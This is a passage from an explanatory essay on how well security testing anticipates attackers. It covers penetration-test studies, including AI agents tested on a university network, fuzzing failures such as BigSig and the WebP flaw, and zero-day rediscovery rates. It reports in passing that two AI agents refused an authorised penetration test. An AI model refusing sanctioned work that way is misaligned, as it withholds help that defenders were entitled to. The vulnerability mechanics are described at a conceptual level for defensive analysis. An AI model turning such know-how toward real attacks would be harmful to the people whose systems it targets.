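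The overlap between the two techniques doesn't give a reliable estimate of the total number of vulnerabilities in OpenMRS. Exploratory testing found one of the 823 vulnerabilities that static analysis found. If it also found one in 823 of all the vulnerabilities, its 185 finds would imply a total of about 152,000, which I doubt anyone would believe. The calculation assumes that flaws one technique finds easily are no harder than average for the other to find, which is plainly false here. For instance, the static tools reported 56 places where the program might leave a database connection or other resource open, which a person typing into a web form would be unlikely to notice. The exploratory testers reported 100 places where they could carry out cross-site scripting.

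Counting rules also account for some of the gap. The static tools reported 233 functions that did too little to stop another website from sending requests in a logged-in user's name, while a dynamic scanner reported a similar weakness once for the whole application. If the researchers had counted the 233 functions as one vulnerability, the static tools' list would have been much shorter and perhaps had one more match.

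The exploratory testers also found 185 vulnerabilities partly because there were 62 of them, all students. A client who hired one or two testers should expect far fewer. In a separate comparison of speed, student teams found an average of 2.2 vulnerabilities per hour by exploratory testing, 1.2 by static analysis, and less than one by each of the other two techniques. But Elder (2021) notes in a short research plan, *Vulnerability Detection is Just the Beginning*, that students did the exploratory testing at the end of their course. Several of them thought that knowing more about security and OpenMRS by then had helped.

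Elder and colleagues were repeating earlier work by Andrew Austin and colleagues on smaller medical records systems. In that work, too, each technique found vulnerabilities that the others missed, although the automated tools found more per hour than the people did. The earlier work also shows that a clean penetration test does not mean a system is secure. One person spent 15 hours on exploratory testing of a system called Tolven and found nothing, while a static tool produced 50 correct alerts on the same system and a dynamic scanner produced 22.

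### People who read the code

Penetration testers usually work from outside, without the source code. Finifter and Wagner studied what reading the code adds, using nine versions of the same web application written in three programming languages. They reviewed the code by hand and ran an automated penetration-testing tool. In his slides on the work, Finifter concludes that manual review was more effective, but that the methods were complementary because they did well on different kinds of vulnerability.

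Reviewers differ a good deal, though. In another experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three common kinds, and none found all seven. More experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate, and those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones.

The instructions reviewers receive also seem to affect what they find. In an experiment on ordinary code review, asking reviewers to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist did not significantly improve detection further, even when the researchers had tailored it to the flaws in the code.

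### Ten professionals on a live university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest thing to a controlled experiment on hired penetration testers. The researchers recruited ten cybersecurity professionals, several of whom had discovered serious vulnerabilities in widely used applications. The target was the real computer science network of a large research university, with about 8,000 machines in 12 subnetworks. Seven subnetworks were open to the internet, and the other five could be reached only through the university's private connection.

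Each tester got $2,000, an account with a student's permissions and a virtual machine to work from. The researchers asked for at least ten hours of work and gave access for four days. The testers could break into machines and restart services but not delete data or take anything offline. The researchers and the university's IT staff then checked each reported vulnerability.

The testers made between 3 and 13 valid findings each, and together they found 49 distinct vulnerabilities. Within days, all ten had found at least one critical vulnerability, the kind that gives an attacker control of a system, even though the university scanned the network every month with a commercial vulnerability scanner and had deadlines for repairs. Some of the 49 may already have been on the scanner's list, waiting for a fix.

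Eight of the ten testers found Windows machines that anyone could control through a small remote-access device called TinyPilot, which required no password. Six got into a Dell server controller that still had its factory username and password. Most of the other vulnerabilities were each found by only one or two testers.

The testers also kept submitting findings throughout their allotted time. If they had been running out of vulnerabilities, the submissions should have thinned out towards the end.

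### How much an eleventh tester would add

Lin and colleagues list every finding with its tester, severity and title, which is enough to roughly estimate the chance that another tester's finding would be new. The ten testers made 69 valid findings. Matching these by title gives 41 vulnerabilities reported by only one tester and eight reported by several, which agrees with the published total of 49.

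The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that another tester's finding is new is 41 in 69, or 59 percent. So an eleventh tester with the average number of valid findings, about seven, would be expected to report about four new vulnerabilities.

The figure changes a lot with severity:

| | Valid findings | Reported by one tester only | Chance that the next finding is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 27 | 6 | 22% |
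| Less severe | 42 | 35 | 83% |
| All | 69 | 41 | 59% |

So the ten testers covered the critical vulnerabilities much better than the others, at least those critical ones that people like them could find in ten hours. Six critical vulnerabilities were each found by only one tester, and three of those six were outdated Dell controllers that the same person reported.

These numbers are based on the assumption that the eleventh tester has the same sort of background as the first ten and works under the same conditions. They also depend on the titles identifying the vulnerabilities correctly, but the titles are short and sometimes vague. With only ten testers, the estimate is likely to be a little too high.

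A bigger problem is that the testers were very unequal. Two of them reported 21 of the 41 vulnerabilities that had a single finder, while another two reported only vulnerabilities that others also found. An eleventh tester might easily add ten new vulnerabilities or none. One person's findings also tend to be similar. Nine of the 13 findings from one of the most productive testers were about outdated software, so that tester's habit of checking version numbers raised the estimate for everyone.

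Testers also didn't always report the vulnerabilities they saw. One tester noted that a directory server was worth investigating but never went back to it, while others reported the same server as a vulnerability. Some testers may also have seen weak encryption settings and decided they weren't worth writing up. The testers therefore probably noticed more of the same things than their reports show.

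The number of remaining vulnerabilities is even harder to estimate. The formula ecologists use for unseen species gives an estimate of about 210. Matching the titles slightly differently, by separating one report from a group and joining two others, still gives 49 distinct vulnerabilities but lowers the estimate to about 130. Neither estimate is very reliable, but both suggest that the ten testers had found well under half of what similar testers could eventually report.

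### AI agents on the same network

Lin and colleagues also ran AI agents on the network, which provides a crude check of the estimate using a different kind of searcher. Their own system, ARTEMIS, uses one model to direct several others working in parallel, and a separate module tries to reproduce each vulnerability before the system reports it. They ran two versions for 16 hours each and scored the first ten hours. The better version submitted 11 findings, nine of them valid, and came second among all participants on a score that combined technical difficulty with severity.

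At least four of the tool's nine valid findings have no obvious counterpart in the human testers' list. They include a weakness in the department's name servers and an open file server that somebody was already using to host malware. That count is reasonably close to the five or so that would be new at a rate of 59 percent, but this is one run and the matching is rough.

The differences between ARTEMIS and the human testers are easier to interpret than the totals. ARTEMIS worked through text commands and struggled with graphical pages, so it missed what eight of the ten people found on the TinyPilot machines. It looked up known problems with TinyPilot, reported some minor misconfigurations and moved on. ARTEMIS did better than the people on an older Dell controller. Modern browsers would not open the controller's login page because its encryption was obsolete, and the human testers gave up.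 Both versions of ARTEMIS connected from the command line with an option that ignores certificate errors, then logged in with the factory password.

Fixing everything the ten professionals reported would still have left that controller on the university's network vulnerable. They could have broken into it without great skill, using a tool they had but didn't think to use.

The researchers then chose four vulnerabilities that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and ran the weaker version again with hints. The hints had five levels, from a detailed description down to just the machine's address, and ARTEMIS had up to two hours at each level. It found all four vulnerabilities at least once. It needed the most detailed hint to find the SQL injection, but only the address to find one of the others. Lin and colleagues conclude that its main difficulty was spotting vulnerabilities, not exploiting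 them.

ARTEMIS had not reported the four vulnerabilities, but it could exploit them once it knew roughly where to look. A system with a clean result may therefore still have vulnerabilities that the same tool could exploit with a hint. An attacker might get such a hint from a former employee, a leaked document or a published report about another organisation's breach.

Other agents did much worse. OpenAI's Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes, and such agents mostly reported the kind of thing a scanner finds. Two more refused the task, although ARTEMIS used the same underlying models without any refusals. A defender who had tried only those two would have learned nothing about the network. All of these agents ran on models from 2025, and far stronger models have since appeared.

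### What a hired tester may not do

Attackers don't work under the rules that the ten professionals accepted, and each rule makes the test less representative in its own way.

Time is the most obvious difference. OWASP's *Code Review Guide*, from a volunteer organisation that publishes web security standards, argues that attackers have more time to find vulnerabilities than defenders have for testing. The professionals at the university worked for about ten hours each, while an ordinary penetration test runs for one or two weeks. Hiring more people doesn't fully make up for short engagements. If a break-in requires one person to spend 40 hours learning an unusual system, ten testers with ten hours each would probably all miss it, even though they work 100 hours in total.

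The scope ruled out some routes of attack. The testers had to stay within the 12 subnetworks and could not attack suppliers or cloud providers. They also could not trick staff into revealing passwords, which real attackers often do.

The ban on causing harm will also skew confirmed findings towards attacks that are safe to carry out. A tester who suspects that an attack would crash a server can report the suspicion, but can't find out what would happen next.

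The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious activity that they would normally have blocked, so the experiment measured what was vulnerable but not whether anyone would have caught an intruder. The testers also had a student account and access to the private subnetworks. All of this made their work easier than an attacker's, so a penetration test can overstate the danger from an outsider as well as understate it.

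Pay affects what testers look for. The professionals received $2,000 whatever they found, and were told to move on if they couldn't find anything severe. Lin and colleagues observe that standard practice in penetration testing favours easily exploitable flaws, and they designed their scoring to reward harder ones instead. A tester with a report due at the end of the week has reason to collect ten easy findings before spending three days on an idea that may not work, while an attacker who wants one particular database needs only a flaw that leads to it.

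Even without these rules, testers and attackers might search differently because they know different things. Elder summarises interviews in which Daniel Votipka and colleagues found that outside hackers and in-house software testers followed a similar process but had different experience, which may explain their different results. A more varied group of searchers did better overall. That fits the university experiment, in which the most valuable addition to ten professionals may have been a searcher that didn't use a web browser.

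### Threat-led tests of banks

Financial regulators have tried to make hired testers behave more like the attackers they stand in for. The Bank of England's CBEST programme and the European Central Bank's TIBER-EU framework both begin with research into who is likely to attack a particular bank and how those groups usually operate. Testers then imitate those groups on the bank's live systems. Only a few people at the bank know about the test, so its defenders respond as they would to a real intrusion. Under TIBER-EU the attack phase lasts at least twelve weeks. If the testers get stuck, the bank can help them, for example with a working account, so that they can test systems deeper in the network.

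This deals with several of the limits. The testers have months instead of days, the defenders have no warning, and tricking staff is usually allowed. In the notation used earlier, the research is meant to bring the tester's distribution P closer to the attacker's distribution Q. The ban on real damage remains, and a bank still can't authorise an attack on a supplier that hasn't agreed to one.

The research can also describe only attackers whom somebody has already observed. If a group changes its methods, or a new group appears with better tools, the test imitates the wrong opponent. A threat-led test probably predicts next year's attacks well only when attackers change slowly.

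There is little public evidence on how well these tests predict attacks. The Bank of England publishes anonymised summaries of CBEST results, which have mostly described familiar problems such as weak passwords, missing patches and staff who fall for deceptive messages. Real intruders exploit the same problems, which is encouraging, but ordinary penetration testers find them too. Results for individual banks are confidential, so outsiders can't check whether a bank's later intruders used a route its testers had found or one they had missed.

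## Vulnerabilities that survived years of fuzzing

Hired testers leave after a few days or weeks, while a fuzzer can run on the same program for years. Even so, serious vulnerabilities have survived years of fuzzing in some widely used software. In several cases, researchers later investigated why.

### BigSig

Ormandy (2021), a researcher at Google's vulnerability-hunting team Project Zero, describes an unusually simple flaw in NSS, Mozilla's cryptography library. One of the library's jobs is to check digital signatures. The vulnerable code did roughly this:

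```
if the signature and the key differ in length:  reject
copy the signature into a buffer of 2,048 bytes
check whether the signature is valid
```

An attacker supplies both the signature and the key, so they can make both longer than 2,048 bytes. The excess overwrites neighbouring memory, including the addresses of functions that NSS is about to call, which may let the attacker run their own code. The overflow happens before NSS checks the signature, so a few kilobytes of the letter A would work as well as a valid one.

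Ormandy named the flaw BigSig. The original code dates from 2003 and became exploitable in 2012. In 2017 the developers repeated the mistake when they added support for another kind of signature.

NSS was one of the first projects in OSS-Fuzz, and Mozilla also ran its own fuzzers on it and built it every night with AddressSanitizer. A static analysis tool had monitored the code since at least 2008. Until 2015, Chrome depended on NSS and Google tested it separately. Coverage of the vulnerable code was good, and AddressSanitizer easily detects this kind of overflow.

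Mozilla's developers missed the vulnerability because they fuzzed the parts of the library separately. One fuzzer generated data for the code that decodes certificates and keys, then discarded the decoded objects, so it may have produced an oversized key but never used one to check a signature. Another fuzzer ran code that verifies certificates, but it varied only the messages around the same few certificates.

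OSS-Fuzz then added up the coverage of all the fuzzers. In the combined figures, both the decoding and the signature check looked well tested, although no fuzzer that reached the check could give it an oversized signature. Ormandy recommends reporting coverage for each fuzzer separately.

Ormandy also criticises a limit of 10,000 bytes on each input, since NSS accepts much larger ones. The limit probably mattered less for this bug, because the key and the signature in Ormandy's demonstration take up about 2,100 bytes each, so a certificate containing both would have fitted.

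The fuzzer that found BigSig used two experimental techniques, but Ormandy doubts they were necessary and thinks even rudimentary fuzzing could have found the bug earlier. An attacker with ordinary tools could therefore also have found it by fuzzing the decoder and the signature check together.

### The WebP flaw

Attackers found the next flaw (CVE-2023-4863) before defenders did. It was in libwebp, the library that Chrome and many other programs use to display WebP images. Apple and Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported it to Google in September 2023. In Isosceles' *The WebP 0day*, the security researcher Ben Hawkes argues that attackers had probably used it to install the spyware Pegasus on the iPhone of someone who worked for a civil society organisation.

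WebP's lossless format gives common values short codes and rare values longer ones. To read these codes quickly, the decoder builds five lookup tables, one after another, in a single block of memory. The programmers had calculated the largest size each table could reach if its codes were valid, and set aside exactly that much space:

```
654 + 630 + 630 + 630 + 410 = 2,954 entries
```

The decoder checked that the codes were valid, but it wrote each table before it finished checking. An attacker could therefore supply four valid tables of the maximum size and then an invalid fifth one that took up 414 entries instead of 410. The decoder wrote the last four entries outside the block. This did not happen if the first four tables were much smaller than the maximum, because everything fitted, or if one of them was invalid, because the decoder rejected the image.

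OSS-Fuzz had covered the lossless decoder extensively. After the attack, Google released a new fuzzer specifically for the table-building routines. Hawkes ran it for a while without finding the flaw. That short run is weak evidence, but SRLabs' *Advanced fuzzing unmasks elusive vulnerabilities* describes a more determined attempt by the lead developer of AFL++. Knowing where the flaw was, the developer collected coverage only from functions involved in the crash and ran many copies of AFL++ in parallel with different settings. None had found the flaw after three days.

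The developer then gave the fuzzer a starting image that already contained two-thirds of the special tables. The fuzzer still took about 40 hours to trigger the overflow. An earlier version of the article mistakenly reported that AFL++ could find the flaw from ordinary images, because a partly corrupted file had accidentally got into the seeds.

The harness and the oracle were both good enough to catch the flaw with the right input. SRLabs found that two of the library's seven existing harnesses crashed immediately when given a 236-byte image that triggers it. Developers at Mozilla, whose browser also contained the library, reported in *Out-of-bounds write in BuildHuffmanTable* that one of their existing fuzzers could detect the flaw in the same way, but they weren't sure why it had never found the flaw by itself.

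SRLabs says the fuzzer missed the vulnerability because it would have had to guess about 20 bytes without any feedback. The same code runs whether the table is exactly the right size or slightly too small, so the fuzzer gets no signal that it is getting closer. The same weakness made the ninth character in the thermostat parser hard to find, but there the fuzzer had to guess only one byte.

Hawkes suspects that the attackers found the flaw by reading the code. A careful reader would notice that the decoder writes to the tables without checking for the end of the block, and might keep looking until they found a way to make it write past the end. That takes persistence, since even with Google's fix to study, Hawkes needed about three days and a lot of help from another researcher to construct an image that triggered the overflow.

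### The FreeType flaw

Hawkes contrasts the WebP flaw with one that attackers used against Chrome in 2020. That flaw was in FreeType, a library that draws text. Both were buffer overflows in heavily fuzzed libraries, but a fuzzer with a suitable harness could have found the FreeType one.

*A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (Stone, 2021) explains how the FreeType vulnerability worked. A font can contain characters stored as PNG images, and a PNG file gives its width and height as 32-bit numbers. FreeType cut these to 16 bits before calculating how much memory to reserve, but used the full numbers when it read the image. The largest 16-bit number is 65,535, so if an image was 65,537 pixels wide and one pixel high, its width wrapped around to 1. FreeType then reserved four bytes, enough for a single pixel, and wrote 262,148 bytes into that space.

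In 2014 a Project Zero researcher reported a different overflow in the same function, and FreeType's developers added a check for images that were too large. By 2020 that check applied to the shortened numbers, so the image above would have passed as one pixel wide.

FreeType had a reputation as a well-fuzzed library. The security researcher j00ru (2016) describes a campaign that fuzzed version 2.5.2 on thousands of processor cores for several days and produced a single crash, which was exploitable. But according to the release notice from FreeType (2020), the flaw in PNG handling first appeared in version 2.6, so the earlier campaign couldn't have found it.

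The notice also says that the flaw affects only copies of FreeType built with the PNG option on. A fuzzer built without that option never runs the vulnerable function. Chromium's log of changes to FreeType's fuzzers has an entry for adding libpng, the library that reads PNG files, from around the time of the attacks. Glazunov (2021), in *CVE-2020-15999*, recommends fuzzing FreeType together with libraries like this one and judges that a manual code review could have found the flaw fairly easily.

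Project Zero disclosed four more bugs in FreeType in June 2026 (Coopersmith, 2026).

### GStreamer, Poppler and Exiv2

NSS and libwebp had good coverage. GitHub's Security Lab has also examined three projects where OSS-Fuzz had left large gaps for years.

GStreamer plays audio and video on many Linux computers, and Ubuntu can run it on a file just to produce a thumbnail. In December 2024, a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in it, after seven years of continuous fuzzing. GStreamer had two active fuzzers, which covered about 19 percent of its code. By comparison, the cryptography library OpenSSL had 139 fuzzers, and the compression library bzip2 had 93 percent coverage. OSS-Fuzz, the service that fuzzed GStreamer, publishes these statistics, so anyone who looked could have seen how little of the code was being tested.

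Poppler, which displays PDF files, had better figures, with 16 fuzzers and coverage of about 60 percent. But it relies on many other libraries, and these appear to have been built without the probes that record coverage, so the fuzzers got no feedback from them. The default Ubuntu document viewer at the time also used DjVuLibre, a library for an old format of scanned documents, which wasn't in the OSS-Fuzz build at all. GitHub's researchers found a vulnerability there that let an attacker take over a computer if its user opened a malicious file. Leaving DjVuLibre out didn't lower Poppler's coverage figure, because that figure covers only code in the build.

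Exiv2 reads and writes the information stored with photographs, such as the date and camera settings. OSS-Fuzz found several vulnerabilities after the project enrolled in 2021, but other researchers were still reporting new ones in 2025. GitHub attributes this to a common habit of fuzzing the code that reads files and paying less attention to the code that writes them. Testers focus on the reading code because the most obvious attack is to send someone a file to open, but a website that converts or resizes its users' photographs also runs the writing code on data from strangers.

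Using many fuzzers doesn't guarantee that they reach all of a program's code. In 2024 Google disclosed a memory error in OpenSSL that had probably been there for two decades. An AI-written harness found it, and Google said that the harnesses people had written for OpenSSL couldn't have (The Hacker News, 2024).

Harnesses can also stop working without anyone noticing. The FuzzingBrain project, which audits OSS-Fuzz harnesses, reported in 2026 that repairing a broken harness had exposed a 25-year-old OpenSSL bug. According to GitHub, some enrolled projects fail to build, so OSS-Fuzz isn't fuzzing them, though their developers may assume that Google is protecting them.

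### Code that runs without failing

Even 100 percent coverage can miss a bug. GitHub's example of the division by zero comes from an invented web server, and the important line amounts to this:

```
size = content_length / (2 × 2156 − padding)
```

The person sending the request chooses `padding`, and the server crashes if it is exactly 4,312. If each of the fuzzer's 1,910 runs had used a random 32-bit number for `padding`, the chance of hitting 4,312 would have been about 1 in 2 million. Coverage feedback doesn't help either, because the server runs the same code for a padding of 4,311 as for a padding of 7.

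GitHub's remedy, which it calls value coverage, is to make the fuzzer track the values of important variables as well as the code that runs. Suppose `padding` can be anything from 0 to 65,535, and the tester divides that into 4,096 ranges of 16 numbers each. The fuzzer treats the first request in each range as a discovery and saves it. One of the saved requests will have a padding between 4,304 and 4,319. If the fuzzer then randomises the last four bits of that number, it has a 1 in 16 chance of hitting 4,312.

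One variable can now add thousands of seeds, so GitHub recommends doing this only for variables that an attacker controls and that affect risky operations. Someone has to pick those variables, and a tester who already suspects the division may find the bug faster by reading that line of code. Some existing tools automate part of this. One libFuzzer option tracks the numbers used in divisions and would help here, but a popular AFL++ feature wouldn't, because it tracks only numbers that the program compares with each other.

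A fuzzer can also run vulnerable code without meeting the conditions that trigger the bug. Ormandy's example is a program with two commands, `foo` and `bar`. The `foo` command fills a block of memory using a length taken from the input, so it can overflow the block. The `bar` command calls the same function with a fixed, safe length. An input that uses `bar` therefore covers all the code that `foo` does, and a little more. A tester who trims the saved inputs to the smallest set with the same coverage will discard the input that uses `foo`, although it was the only one from which the fuzzer could easily have reached the bug. Ormandy's experimental fuzzer recorded which functions had called which, so it would have kept both inputs.

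### Limits on size and time

Fuzzers run a program on huge numbers of inputs, so testers limit how large each input can be and how long the program can spend on it. Fuzzing can't find some bugs within those limits because they only appear with larger or slower inputs.

Galloway (2024), a Google engineer, found such a vulnerability in dav1d, a video decoder used by many web browsers. The decoder's harness in OSS-Fuzz rejected any frame larger than 4,096 by 4,096 pixels. dav1d itself had no such limit by default on 64-bit computers and would accept a frame of 50,000 by 50,000. Galloway removed the harness's limit and ran the fuzzer with several decoding threads and a detector for undefined arithmetic. This exposed a calculation that overflowed on very large frames and made the decoder write outside its memory.

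The limit was meant to prevent a stream of useless reports, since OSS-Fuzz gave each fuzzer only 2.5 gigabytes of memory and large frames would have exceeded that. Galloway suggests occasionally running fuzzers with much more memory, and recommends looking for vulnerabilities wherever a harness has an artificial limit. Attackers can look there too, because the harnesses are public.

GitHub describes more extreme cases. A bug in the XML library libxml2 requires an input larger than two gigabytes, while AFL accepts at most one megabyte. A bug in Poppler appears only after the program has increased a counter about 4.3 billion times. This took 12 hours in a demonstration, while fuzzers usually allow each input between 1 and 10 milliseconds.

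These limits probably hurt defenders less than you would expect from the numbers, because some of them affect attackers too. GitHub considers the Poppler attack unrealistic because the victim would have to leave the file open for 12 hours, but a video with an enormous frame is much easier to deliver.

### What more computing would cure

Whether more fuzzing would find a missed bug depends on why the fuzzer missed it.

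| Cause | Examples | Would more computing help? |
|---|---|---|
| No harness reaches the code | FreeType's PNG code, DjVuLibre, most of GStreamer | No |
| The code runs, but without the value or state that triggers the bug | The division by zero, the WebP flaw | Only if the trigger is fairly simple |
| Inputs are too large or too slow for the fuzzer's limits | dav1d, libxml2 | Yes, if testers also raise the limits |
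| Metrics hide a gap | BigSig | No |
| Nobody maintains the fuzzers | GStreamer, OpenSSL's broken harness | No |

The division by zero and the WebP flaw have the same kind of cause, but finding the WebP flaw by trying inputs requires a far larger search. In 2017 Google reported that OSS-Fuzz was running 10 trillion inputs a day. At that rate, trying every 32-bit value of `padding` would take 37 seconds, while trying every combination of 20 bytes would take about 4 × 10³² years. Hawkes found that many different tables cause the overflow, so a fuzzer would not need to try every combination, but there would have to be an astronomical number of such tables to shorten the search to even a few years.

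Finding the WebP flaw required working out what the tables had to look like. Until recently only people could do this, but in 2026 AI models found old bugs in FFmpeg and OpenBSD, which people had tested for many years.

The strongest argument for using more computing power comes from two image libraries. Gaynor recalls in *Notes on fuzzing ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick* that others had already fuzzed and audited both widely, and that one experienced tester believed no easy bugs were left. Gaynor and a colleague added the libraries to OSS-Fuzz in 2017 and 2018. OSS-Fuzz began finding security issues within hours and eventually found more than 425.

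Gaynor attributes much of the result to scale. OSS-Fuzz seemed to use about 30 processor cores for each harness. With more than 100 harnesses for each library, that would be over 6,000 cores. But at the same time, each image format got its own harness, and OSS-Fuzz used a detector for uninitialised memory that few testers bothered to set up. It also reported the minor bugs that slow a fuzzer down, which encouraged developers to fix them. If the computing needed to find each further bug grows exponentially, as Böhme and Falk found, extra computing alone is unlikely to explain 425 issues. The harnesses and the new detector probably account for many of them.

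OSS-Fuzz could also use its existing computers better. SRLabs criticises it for stopping each fuzzer after a few hours, because a slow program may spend much of that time starting up. OSS-Fuzz's method of merging results loses 10 to 20 percent of the coverage that AFL++ finds.

Some bugs remain unfixed long after a fuzzer finds them. Ding and Le Goues found that developers took a median of 12 days to fix bugs that occur so often that they stop a fuzzer from exploring the code beyond them, compared with 4 days for other bugs, though the frequent ones should be urgent. About 22 percent of all the bugs in their data were still unfixed when they collected it, including most of those that OSS-Fuzz couldn't reliably reproduce and 12 percent of those it could. Attackers can read about any bug that is still unfixed after the 90-day disclosure deadline.

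### The bugs that fuzzing removed

All these cases come from people who set out to explain a failure. Bugs that a fuzzer catches within days rarely get a detailed article, so case reports make fuzzing look less effective than it is.

OSS-Fuzz has a much larger record. After five months it had found about 1,000 bugs in 47 projects, including 264 potential vulnerabilities. By May 2025 it had helped find and fix 13,000 vulnerabilities, an average of about 13 for each of roughly 1,000 projects. These fixes took a large number of vulnerabilities away from attackers, even if many of them would have been of little use.

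Fuzzing can also find bugs quickly. Ding and Le Goues found that OSS-Fuzz detected half of the bugs in their data within five days of their introduction, and that developers fixed half of the ones they repaired within 5.3 days of detection. Kato and colleagues cite a study with a much longer median of 324 days from introduction to repair. The difference may arise because Ding and Le Goues took their starting dates from OSS-Fuzz's records, which would make bugs that predate a project's enrolment look newer than they were.

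These figures also have a selection effect, in the opposite direction, because they include only bugs that OSS-Fuzz found. OSS-Fuzz never found BigSig, so the median detection time excludes it, even though it went undetected for nine years after it became exploitable. Ding and Le Goues also found that discoveries often came in bursts separated by long quiet periods, so a project with no new reports for months may still receive many more.

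The share of vulnerabilities that fuzzing misses would be more useful than either kind of evidence, but nobody can calculate it without knowing how many vulnerabilities exist. Attacks don't reveal it either. Suppose attackers would eventually have found 100 flaws in a library, but fuzzing removes 90 of them first. The attackers then use the other ten, so every attack involves a flaw that fuzzing missed. Fuzzing looks useless, although it prevented nine-tenths of the attacks. But the attacks would look the same if no attacker would ever have found or wanted the 90 flaws.

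To tell these two situations apart, researchers would need to know whether attackers had been finding the same flaws as the fuzzers. This is hard to check from public records. Ding and Le Goues studied 23,907 bugs and could link only 98 to an entry in the CVE list, where most people would look for a match.

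## How often attackers and defenders find the same vulnerability

If testers search the way attackers do, the two groups should often find the same flaws. When two parties independently find the same vulnerability, security researchers call it rediscovery, or a bug collision. Rediscovery is fairly direct evidence that testers' findings are representative of attackers', but its rate is hard to interpret without some idea of how many flaws exist and how hard each side has looked.

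Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, all equally easy to find, and a testing team and an attacker each independently find 100 of them. On average they will have 10 in common, so the testers will have found only a tenth of the attacker's flaws, even though both sides search in the same way. If each side finds 500, they will share about 250, or half of the attacker's flaws. A low rate of overlap can therefore mean that there are too many flaws for anyone to have found most of them, as in Ross Anderson's example of the lone attacker, which calls for more testing. It can also mean that testers search differently from attackers, which calls for different testers.

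The overlap rate also depends on whose flaws are in the denominator. If an attacker knows of 10 flaws, testers know of 1,000, and five are on both lists, those five are 50 percent of the attacker's list but 0.5 percent of the testers'.

### A private collection of exploits

Attackers rarely let anyone count their exploits. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart, researchers at the US think tank RAND Corporation, obtained data on 207 zero-day exploits that a private company had collected between 2002 and 2016. They don't name the company, but some of its researchers had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products. Its collection is therefore a plausible stand-in for what a well-funded attacker might hold.

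Ablon and Bogart found that other people had discovered and made public about 40 percent of the vulnerabilities by March 2016. To get a yearly rate, they assumed that the company checked its collection once a year and discarded any exploit whose vulnerability had become public. In the median year, it would have lost 5.76 percent of the collection. With a check every 90 days, the median loss was 0.87 percent per check.

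They also estimated how long exploits stay secret, applying survival analysis to 127 of the exploits to account for those still secret when the study ended. They estimated that a quarter stayed secret for less than 1.5 years, half for less than 5.1 years and three-quarters for less than 9.5 years, with an average of 6.9 years.

These figures fit together less well than they seem to. The average comes from a model in which an exploit faces the same risk of disclosure every year, and an average life of 6.9 years then implies a yearly risk of:

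```
1 − e^(−1/6.9) = 13.5 percent
```

That is more than twice the headline rate. Part of the gap is probably because 5.76 percent is a median. The rate varied widely between years, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points, so a few years with high rates could have pushed the average well above the median. The yearly calculation also included exploits whose status was unknown.

The 40 percent figure is a share of the whole collection, including many exploits the company had held for only a few years. But under the same model, an exploit has about an 87 percent chance of becoming public within 14 years.

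### What the RAND rate can support

Critics have objected that RAND's data cannot support a collision rate. Ablon and Bogart wanted to inform the debate over whether governments should keep zero-days secret, which depends on how often a rival government or a criminal finds the same flaw. Measuring that would require access to the rivals' secret collections, but RAND had only one collection, which it compared with public disclosures. Ablon and Bogart admit they assume that public and private searchers behave somewhat alike, and they call the assumption weak. Ablon repeated the caveat in an interview for CyberScoop's *Zero-day study*. But the report's headline finding, that others had discovered about 5.7 percent of a stockpile after a year, does not include it.

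The sample may also be unreliable. It omits 20 to 30 exploits that were too sensitive to share, and outsiders can't check the rest. A company that sells secret exploits benefits if people believe that keeping them secret does little harm.

The objection is strong as an argument about stockpiling. It is weaker on the question of how well testers anticipate attackers, because RAND did compare an attacker's flaws with flaws found by people who disclose their findings. For that question, the main weakness of RAND's data is that they come from a single, self-selected company.

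The rate may also be too low, since software companies sometimes find and fix a flaw without announcing it. Some of the exploits stopped working because developers rewrote the code, apparently without knowing that it contained a vulnerability. Ablon and Bogart did not count these as collisions.

Attackers can also keep the overlap low on purpose. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private exploit developers may want to examine the most complex parts of a program to beat fuzzers and public bug hunters. An attacker who wants an exploit to last has good reason to search where testers don't. If testers make their tests more representative of what attackers find, attackers may respond by searching elsewhere.

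### Testers who find each other's bugs

In the revised version of *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found a much higher rate of rediscovery in public records. They collected more than 4,300 vulnerabilities and estimated that 15 to 20 percent had at least two independent discoverers within a year. For Chrome, the rate was 12.57 percent within 60 days. For Android, it was 13.9 percent within 60 days, 20 percent within 90 and a little over 21 percent within 120.

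The Android rate flattens quickly, perhaps because developers fix a flaw once somebody reports it, and then nobody else can find it in the current version. A flaw that an attacker keeps secret stays open to rediscovery for years. The two studies therefore differ in several ways at once:

| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 207 exploits from one company | More than 4,300 vulnerabilities from public records |
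| First finder | A company that kept the flaw secret | Usually someone who reported it |
| Second finder | Someone who made it public | Usually someone else who reported it |
| Rediscovery within a year | 5.76 percent in the median year, or 13.5 percent from the average life | 15 to 20 percent |

RAND's rate measures how often testers find flaws an attacker knows about, while Herr and colleagues' rate mostly measures how often testers find the same flaws as each other. Testers may resemble one another more than they resemble attackers, as the eleven scanners on the photo-sharing site were more like one another than like the students, but the two rates don't establish this. Chrome and Android attract an unusual number of bug hunters, who would often find the same flaws even if they searched in the same way as everyone else. The company's exploits covered many kinds of software, and it may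 have kept the ones it thought others were least likely to find.

*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) makes a better comparison by holding the software constant, first for Firefox and then for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. It reports significant differences in the types of vulnerabilities that internal security teams, outside bug hunters and attackers found, and recommends paying bug hunters more to look for the types that attackers are likely to exploit. This is more direct evidence that testers are unrepresentative of attackers, although differences in type don't show how many of the same flaws the groups found.

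Herr and colleagues also combined their rediscovery rates with an estimate of how many vulnerabilities the US National Security Agency keeps secret. They suggested that rediscovery of those vulnerabilities may account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. The number the agency keeps is itself secret, so their estimate of it is a guess. They also applied a rate measured mostly among people who report bugs to people who exploit them, which is much the same weak assumption that RAND made.

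### Attackers who return to known flaws

A tester's finding may be a clue to the flaw an attacker uses later, even if the two rarely find exactly the same one. According to Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023), 17 of the 41 zero-days that defenders caught attackers using in 2022 were variants of publicly known vulnerabilities. The share was 25 percent in 2020. A variant may be the same mistake in another part of the program, another route to the same mistake, or an old flaw that has come back.

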